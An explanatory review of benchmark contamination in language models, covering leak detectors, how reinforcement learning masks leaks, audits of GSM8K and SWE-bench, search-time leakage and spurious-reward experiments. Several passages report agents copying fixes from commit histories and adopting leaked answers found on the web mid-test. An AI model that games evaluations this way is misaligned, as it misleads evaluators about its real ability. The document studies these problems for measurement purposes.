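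ConStat measures how inflated a model's score is relative to other models. If the same leak inflated the reference models' scores, the suspect model looks normal. The method also fails when training on leaked items raises scores on new items too, as happened when Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR.

### How reinforcement learning hides a leak

Most of these detectors date from when models learned mainly by imitating text. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, also undergo extensive reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests whether ten detectors still work on them.

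The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions of six reasoning benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model, and kept the other half as clean items. They then trained it further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This stage used only clean questions. An outsider would not have the leaked solutions, so the detectors examined the model's own answers. Their average AUCs were:

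| Detector | What it measures | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiRA | Probability relative to a model trained on similar data | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Loss | Average log-probability of all tokens | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | Log-probability of the least probable tokens | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Max-K% | Log-probability of the most probable tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Ref | Probability relative to another model | 0.66 | 0.58 |
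| CDD | Similarity of repeated answers | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Zlib | Probability relative to how well the text compresses | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Verbatim | Word-for-word reproduction | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Neighbor | Change in probability when the text changes slightly | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Min-K%++ | Min-K% with normalized probabilities | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Half the detectors performed close to chance even before reinforcement learning. Of the others, only LiRA still worked well afterwards, and it requires data similar to the model's training data, which outsiders rarely have. Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% were all near chance after 156 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, a short run by current standards.

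The model kept most of its benefit from the leak after GRPO, even though the evidence of contamination faded. Before GRPO, it scored 8.8 points higher than a model fine-tuned only on clean data. The researchers reported an inflation of 7.1 points after GRPO, but they were comparing it with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model with the same GRPO training, the gap was 5.0 points.

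The researchers trace the effect to clipping, a standard part of GRPO and related algorithms that limits how much any one answer can change the model. Correct answers to unseen questions vary more than correct answers to leaked ones, and clipping removes more of the unusual answers. The model then learns from more typical answers, and its confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on leaked ones. In an experiment that supports this explanation, GRPO cut the AUC of the Loss detector by 14 points with clipping and by only 2 without it.

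Leaks at the very end of training were even harder to detect. The researchers fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on leaked questions with worked solutions. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet LiRA's AUC ranged from only 0.52 to 0.66 across the four models. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the clean half of each benchmark as on the leaked half, which left almost no difference to detect.

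CoDeC and ConStat were not among the ten detectors. There is some evidence that methods for whole datasets are more robust. Lau and colleagues' detector performed at least as well after fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, for every model except OLMo 7B. But they were looking for pre-training text, and preference training does not reward a model for reaching a correct answer.

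### When the leak happens during reinforcement learning

A benchmark can also leak into the reinforcement learning data. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why probability-based detectors should struggle here. Pre-training and fine-tuning directly raise the probability of the text in the training data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's own answers, the benchmark's reference solution may never appear in training, in which case training doesn't directly raise its probability.

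The training does tend to leave a different trace. A model that repeatedly earns rewards on a question often settles into one way of solving it. Tao and colleagues' method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can get away from that solution. It uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

*H*ₜ = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain, and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two tokens.

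The model answers the question, and the investigator records the entropy at each token. The investigator then shows the model its answer, asks for a different solution, and records the entropies again. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences, reduced if their lengths differ. A high score means that the model largely repeated itself despite the instruction, which suggests that it trained on the question.

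To test Self-Critique, researchers put half of the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and half of two sets of artificial logic puzzles into a reinforcement learning dataset. Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. On the same two models, Min-K% scored 0.49 and 0.42, and the best existing detector scored 0.59 and 0.54. The ranking is fairly consistent, but each AIME has only 30 problems. With 15 leaked and 15 clean, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09.

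An investigator with access to a model's weights can examine its internal representations. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's representation of a question changes when they reword it or blank out key information. Their best AUC was 0.80, but they took the leaked problems from each model's training set and the clean ones from AIME 2026, so their detector may partly be distinguishing between the two sources.

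Even at its best, LaRA is too inaccurate to judge single items. It detected 46% of leaked problems and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. At those rates, on a benchmark of 1,000 items with 100 leaks, LaRA would flag 46 leaked items and 45 clean ones.

### What a negative result establishes

A negative result is evidence only against the kinds of leak that the method can detect. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination when they tested several open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. From their experiments with planted test sets, they conclude that the models probably had not seen most of these benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. This bound is useful for exact copies in the published order, but it does not cover paraphrases. *DVD* (2026) reports that widely used detectors failed or gave unstable results on models trained only on variants of test items.

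*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that detectors look for past contamination and cannot certify that a benchmark will stay clean. The next version of the model may train on it. Examining a model's training also cannot rule out search-time contamination.

A positive result has limits too, because none of these methods except ConStat estimates how many points the exposure added.

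Some evaluators therefore change the test, which they can do without knowing whether the old one leaked. After their CoDeC audit, Senatorov and colleagues kept GSM8K's word problems but gave the signs +, −, × and ÷ a new meaning in each one, so that a memorized answer would be wrong whatever a detector found. All five models they audited had a CoDeC score of 0% on the altered version, but that is weak evidence by itself, because Zawalski and colleagues found that formatting changes also lower the score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* warns, however, that minor modifications are inadequate for reasoning models, because what they learn from leaked questions can carry over to similar ones.

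## Contamination found in widely used benchmarks

### GSM8K and its newly written twin

Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a new test of the same kind as GSM8K, to check scores on the original (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and invented new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. They wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 remained after checks for errors and for a match with GSM8K.

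The new test, GSM1k, seems to be about as hard as GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests.

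Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families had a gap, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, had little or no gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which points to memorization, but the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

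Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps among the top models. Frontier developers may have been more careful with their data, or their models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This explanation fits the formula for score inflation, in which a model with few failures has little to gain from a leak, and it means that a small gap does not show that a model never saw GSM8K. Even the models with large gaps had real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems.

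Later searches of public text have found many other benchmarks online. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public bulletin, classes 28.4% of MMLU as contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a large open training corpus, and 9.0% to 13.5% in web snapshots from the first half of 2025. MMLU-Pro, a harder version, dates from 2024, but the bulletin also finds 5.5% of it in the Pile, a corpus from 2020, so those questions were online before the benchmark existed.

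Models tend to score higher on leaked items. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found score gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the HumanEval and MBPP tasks most and least similar to the training data. Leaked items also tend to be easier, which probably explains some of the gap.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI developers adopted it as their standard test of coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

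Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that the maintainers of a public Python library had already fixed. The model gets the library's code from before the fix and the text of the original bug report or request, and has to write its own fix. The fix must pass every test in two hidden sets. The first set checks that the problem is gone, so its tests fail on the old code. The second checks that the model has not broken anything else, so its tests already pass on the old code. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, drew on 12 libraries. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for the Verified version.

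By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

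In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that the request never mentions. One hidden test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that the request does not describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests cover all three that the original fix dealt with. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

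The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI chose to audit, but the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's developers had introduced it in version 4.1.

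Researchers could disagree about whether this is contamination. Angulo and colleagues ask whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Django's release notes would have been on the web anyway, so by that test this case would not count. Palavalli and colleagues would count it because the notes gave away part of the solution. A clean model for this task would have to know nothing about any version of Django released since the fix.

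### How faulty tests make a leak more valuable

A strong model usually solves a sound task with or without a leak, so memory adds little. On a faulty task, even a very good model usually fails unless it knows the unstated requirement, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass. The ability *a* in the formula for score inflation is close to 0 on faulty tasks, so almost every remembered answer raises the score.

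Suppose two models each solve 397 of the 418 tasks outside the faulty group, or 95%. The first fails all 82 faulty tasks, while the second passes 20 of them because it has memorized their hidden requirements. They score 79.4% and 83.4%, although they are equally good at programming. The problem gets worse as models improve, because faulty tasks make up a growing share of the tasks they still fail.

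Contamination can also hide faults in a benchmark's tasks. If every model fails a task, its designers have a reason to inspect it, but once a few models pass it from memory, it looks like an ordinary hard task.

### What the models could recite

To find out how far the leak had spread, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, original fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the other model.

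All three models could recite parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 got a hint about a Django task, which was to avoid a database query when the username is missing. It wrote the exact two lines that the maintainers had added, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint. Gemini 3 Flash got only the ID of another Django task and reproduced details of its description and the exact fix, down to the line numbers.

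The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and the code below it from the astronomy library Astropy. But the fix was to delete those lines, so they were already in the public code, where an agent taking the test could read them. GPT-5's question had also described what the fix was about.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. A model can also memorize an answer without using it, as Magar and Schwartz showed with BERT. The audit is therefore good evidence that the leak reached models from several developers, but it does not measure how much the leak inflated their scores. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score.

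### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from the histories of public and private software projects. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder leaks, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Two months later, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 included a note about evidence of memorization beside the SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar note covering SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

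The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review with five software engineers per task, the count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

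Some of the broken tasks are too strict. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specify a single space, but the hidden test requires two. Other tasks are too lenient, because their tests pass incomplete fixes. The engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

The score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 passes. If the engineers' count is right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of these. The remaining 36 or more must come from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model might pass such a task by using the conventions of the surrounding code to guess what the tests expect, by remembering the original fix, or by finding that fix during the evaluation.

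The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. According to The Decoder, after the firm replaced it with another test, DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Since the two tests have different tasks and different faults, the new ranking does not show how much the copying had affected the old one.

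OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task for either benchmark, as Ganhotra notes, so other researchers cannot recalculate the scores on the sound tasks alone. He argues that a leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes these verdicts, along with checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Two leaks that developers disclosed in July 2026

A consortium of German research institutions and companies released a 30-billion-parameter model, Soofi S, in July 2026 and published much of its training data. One of the datasets, QA-base, contained reworded questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. The consortium had meant to include only questions that the benchmarks' creators had set aside for training, but people who examined the dataset found reworded test questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, including some from its widely used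 subset, GPQA Diamond.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the consortium's software selected training data by label. It included GPQA's test questions because they carry the default label "train" on Hugging Face, although GPQA has no training questions. The same kind of error affected three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate Soofi S.

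Nobody noticed the leak during training because the scores looked normal. In the phase that included the leaked questions, the GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% without a sudden jump, and the HumanEval score rose even more, by 18.3 points.

The consortium has no clean version of Soofi S, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, allows a rough comparison. Soofi S originally beat it by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). On two other tests that cover science, ARC-Challenge and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, its lead was only about 1 point. This suggests the leak accounts for a good part of the 9.6 points. But the two models trained on different data, and Soofi S also led by more than 15 points on competition mathematics in English,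 so it may be better at some kinds of reasoning. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, few enough for chance to move a score by several points.

Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated every model's average, which left the ranking unchanged. They now check each data source against a list of genuine training sets and search the final training data for runs of words that match a test item. The list should prevent the same mistake, but the search would probably have missed these questions because rewording defeats such filters. Members of the project told The Decoder that the case shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the leak only by reading the data.

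Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, trained the model Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of its code had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage on the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor called the exact impact unclear and left the score out of its results.

Cursor has since moved to a new version of the benchmark and reports a score of 48.6% on it for the later model Grok 4.7. Because both the test and the model have changed, this score cannot be used to estimate the earlier advantage. Outsiders could not have discovered the leak, since they have no access to CursorBench or the training data. Keeping a benchmark private protects it from web crawlers, but its owner can still train a model on the material behind it.

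### Answers that agents find during the test

Deep research agents search the web and read pages over many steps before they answer a question. In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often such agents come across the benchmark itself. They distinguish three levels of leak:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include pages that appear to host benchmark or exam material, such as a dataset on Hugging Face.
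- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the correct answer.

The researchers identified suspicious search results by their web addresses and looked for long stretches of text shared between each page and the question. They then used a language model to check whether the page gave away the answer. On one benchmark, where people had also labeled the leaks, the model found 83.3% of the answer leaks with no false positives.

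Most of their experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on medical questions. In one run, the agent found the answer on a page from Chegg, a homework-help site, and abandoned its own line of reasoning to adopt it. The results across six benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found on the web | Score without search | Score with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
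| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (subset) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Leaked answers can raise a benchmark score by no more than the percentage of questions they cover. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by about 12 points, but the agent found explicit answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Unless the judge missed many leaks, most of that gain came from ordinary research. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, leaked answers could explain much more of the gain.

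Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised the agent's score on questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4 points. That matches the difference between its score of 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 with no leak of any kind. The comparison assumes that both groups are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the same calculation would suggest that leaks lowered the agent's score, because it scored 90.2% on the questions with no sign of a leak and 87.3% overall. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which can explain at most 2 of the 4 points.

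The evidence that agents use the answers they find is stronger. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 19% of cases when it found a leaked answer and in 79% one turn later. The first figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong. Finding the question without the answer did not consistently help.

A high leakage rate does not necessarily inflate scores by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

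### Private benchmarks and the rise in scores

If contamination were the main reason that scores rise, benchmarks with secret test items should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in 60 benchmarks, of which 56 were public and 4 private. They measure saturation with an index:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

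Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers calculate SE as if a benchmark had the square root of its number of items. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. The standard error is then 4.4 points, *R* is 0.45, and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 82%, the index would be 0.07.

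Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had a saturation index of 0.7 or more. Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, and the private ones were no less saturated after the researchers accounted for age. A benchmark's age and number of items predicted saturation most consistently, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. The link with size is partly due to how the index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller standard error.

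This is only weak evidence against contamination as a cause. The study had just four private benchmarks, so it could have missed a considerable difference. The index also measures how close the best models' scores are, not how inflated they are. A leak that raised all five scores by about the same amount would hardly change it, and a leak that helped only the leading model would make the benchmark look less saturated. Private benchmarks can also leak, as the CursorBench case shows. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers' repeated efforts to improve on a fixed test bring the top scores together even without a leak, but they acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data.

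There are reasons to doubt that contamination explains most of the rise in scores. The strongest models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k's new problems as on GSM8K's old ones. For memorization alone to raise a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3%, it would have had to turn 74% of the model's failures into passes. In February 2026, OpenAI could not get any model to recite a complete fix from that benchmark. Better models, lenient tests and copying from commit histories probably all contributed to the rise, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

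Contamination is a more plausible explanation for the last few points on an old public benchmark, which also decide which model ranks first. The strongest models already solve most of the sound tasks, and a model can hardly pass many of the remaining ones without inside knowledge.

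## Reinforcement learning and leaked test items

A model whose pre-training data included benchmark items usually goes through reinforcement learning before it is tested. This stage can strengthen the model's memorization of those items, and the questions used in it can also include test items.

### How RLVR strengthens an answer

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly for mathematics and code. With GRPO, each round of training has four steps:

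1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm works out how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the above-average answers and lowers it in the others. Clipping limits the size of each change.

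The quantity in step 3 is the advantage, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write as

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

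The grading program checks only the final answer, so a memorized answer gets the same reward as one the model worked out. Suppose a model has memorized an answer but recalls it in only one attempt in ten. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, its pass@16, is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If that question is in the reinforcement learning data, training will usually reward the recalled answer and make the model more likely to recall it again.

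Test questions sometimes get into training data by accident. For example, Olmo 3's data included ZebraLogic puzzles. Test-time reinforcement learning deliberately trains a model on test questions, without their reference answers, and treats the model's own most common answer as correct.

Even if the reinforcement learning data contains no test questions, training on it might help a model use what it has already memorized, for instance by making it more confident or teaching it to present its answers properly. In 2025, a strange result led researchers to ask whether this was happening.

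### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. The training questions came from a different dataset than the test, MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

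| Reward | What earned it | Change in score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of one half | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Other model families did not respond this way. In a similar comparison by Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Mirage or Method?*, 2025), Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 32.5% to 38.6% on MATH-500 with correct rewards but fell to 26.8% with random ones.

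The age of the test also seemed to matter. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorization of the older problems would explain this pattern, though each AIME has only 30 problems, which is a small sample.

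### Completing test questions from memory

In July 2025, a separate team proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that Qwen had memorized the benchmarks and that random rewards helped it retrieve the answers. They tested this by giving models only the beginning of each question. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many positive integers *n* > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

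With the first 60% of each question, the models completed the rest exactly in these percentages of cases:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three rows are hard to explain without contamination. A model cannot work out from mathematical skill which words a problem's author chose, and the effect disappears on the newest tests.

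Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer to the original question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions and 72.2% of the full ones. Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4% of the shortened questions, but this is nearly useless as a comparison because the model solved only 1.6% of the full ones. The fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so some shortened questions can be answered without exceptional memorization.

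On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 of the 30 problems when it had the whole question, and also solved 4 when it had 80%, 60% or 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it solved 5 problems with the whole question, 1 with 80% and none with 60%.

The newer Qwen3 models show the same pattern before post-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the questions. The post-trained Qwen3-14B, built on the same pre-training, completed only 7.4%. A low completion rate in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean.

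### The test on new arithmetic problems

To find out whether random rewards work without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new problems, which they call RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. The correct answers are often long decimals, so a reward only for exact matches would almost never be paid. They gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, the reward is

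*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + *ε*), 1),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 210 earns 0.475.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, once with five-step and once with ten-step problems. Correct rewards raised the model's score steadily, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which penalize correct answers, quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

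The arithmetic experiment alone cannot support that conclusion, because arithmetic is a poor substitute for MATH-500. The arithmetic problems state the calculation outright, so the model does not have to choose a method, and good problem-solving habits help little. Each problem also asks for a boxed answer, so the model has less to gain from learning the format. Random rewards may have failed because the model had no habits that would help on these problems, rather than because it had no memorized answers. The success of correct rewards is also less surprising because the training and test problems came from the same generator, while the MATH-500 experiments trained on other kinds of questions.

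New competition problems matched to MATH-500 in difficulty, as GSM1k was to GSM8K, would make a better comparison. LiveMathBench resembles MATH-500 more than arithmetic does, but it is much harder, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 7% of it.

### Reasoning habits learned in pre-training

Shao and colleagues argue instead that random rewards bring out useful behaviors that a model already has. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote out the predicted output. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 35.0% of those in ordinary language. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code.

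To change the habit directly, the researchers made the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same instruction cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, which helps to explain why encouraging old habits does not help every model. But code cannot be the whole explanation, because when the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, although the format reward stopped helping.

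A model's habits are also hard to separate from what it has memorized. In one answer, the model wrote code to calculate a distance and gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It might have learned to predict what such code prints, or seen this problem with its solution. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which suggests it was not just recalling fixed answers. But it stopped using code when they put the questions into a different story. A habit that depends on a benchmark's wording may itself come from training on close copies of the benchmark's questions.

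The stronger evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation comes from tasks other than mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* applies the truncated-question test to Operation, part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, and finds no exact completions by either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama. Random rewards still raised Qwen's score on Operation from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Such rewards generally did not help on tasks where the models started out weak. The paper's explanation is that a model benefits from poor rewards when it already has the ability to do the task, as measured by pass@k. The truncated-question test would miss a leak of reworded questions, but a leak in both model families seems less likely than a common effect of training.

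### Recovering from an unfamiliar prompt

Much of the gain on MATH-500 has a simpler source, the chat template, which wraps each question in markers that present it as a user's turn in a conversation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had little training on such markers. Wu and colleagues found that it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it.

Shao and colleagues' model rose from 49.4% to 70.8% when trained with random rewards, about the same gain as one could get by removing the template without any training. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, more than removing the template would explain.

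This also fits the difference between models. The template lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 27.6 points, and that model also gained from random rewards. It lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by only 4.8 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's by 1.4, so those two models had little to recover and gained little. A follow-up blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that changing the prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more broadly that several papers on reinforcement learning reported scores that were too low for their original models.

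*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) rescored models' answers from before and after RLVR with a program that accepts an answer in a box or in plain text. On three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, 82% of the apparent gain vanished, because the trained models had mainly learned to put the same answers in boxes. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, almost none of the gain vanished, and 96% to 97% of outputs with a readable answer contained a box both before and after training. The template must have hurt Qwen in some way other than by leaving out the box, perhaps by causing worse reasoning or responses that never reached a conclusion.

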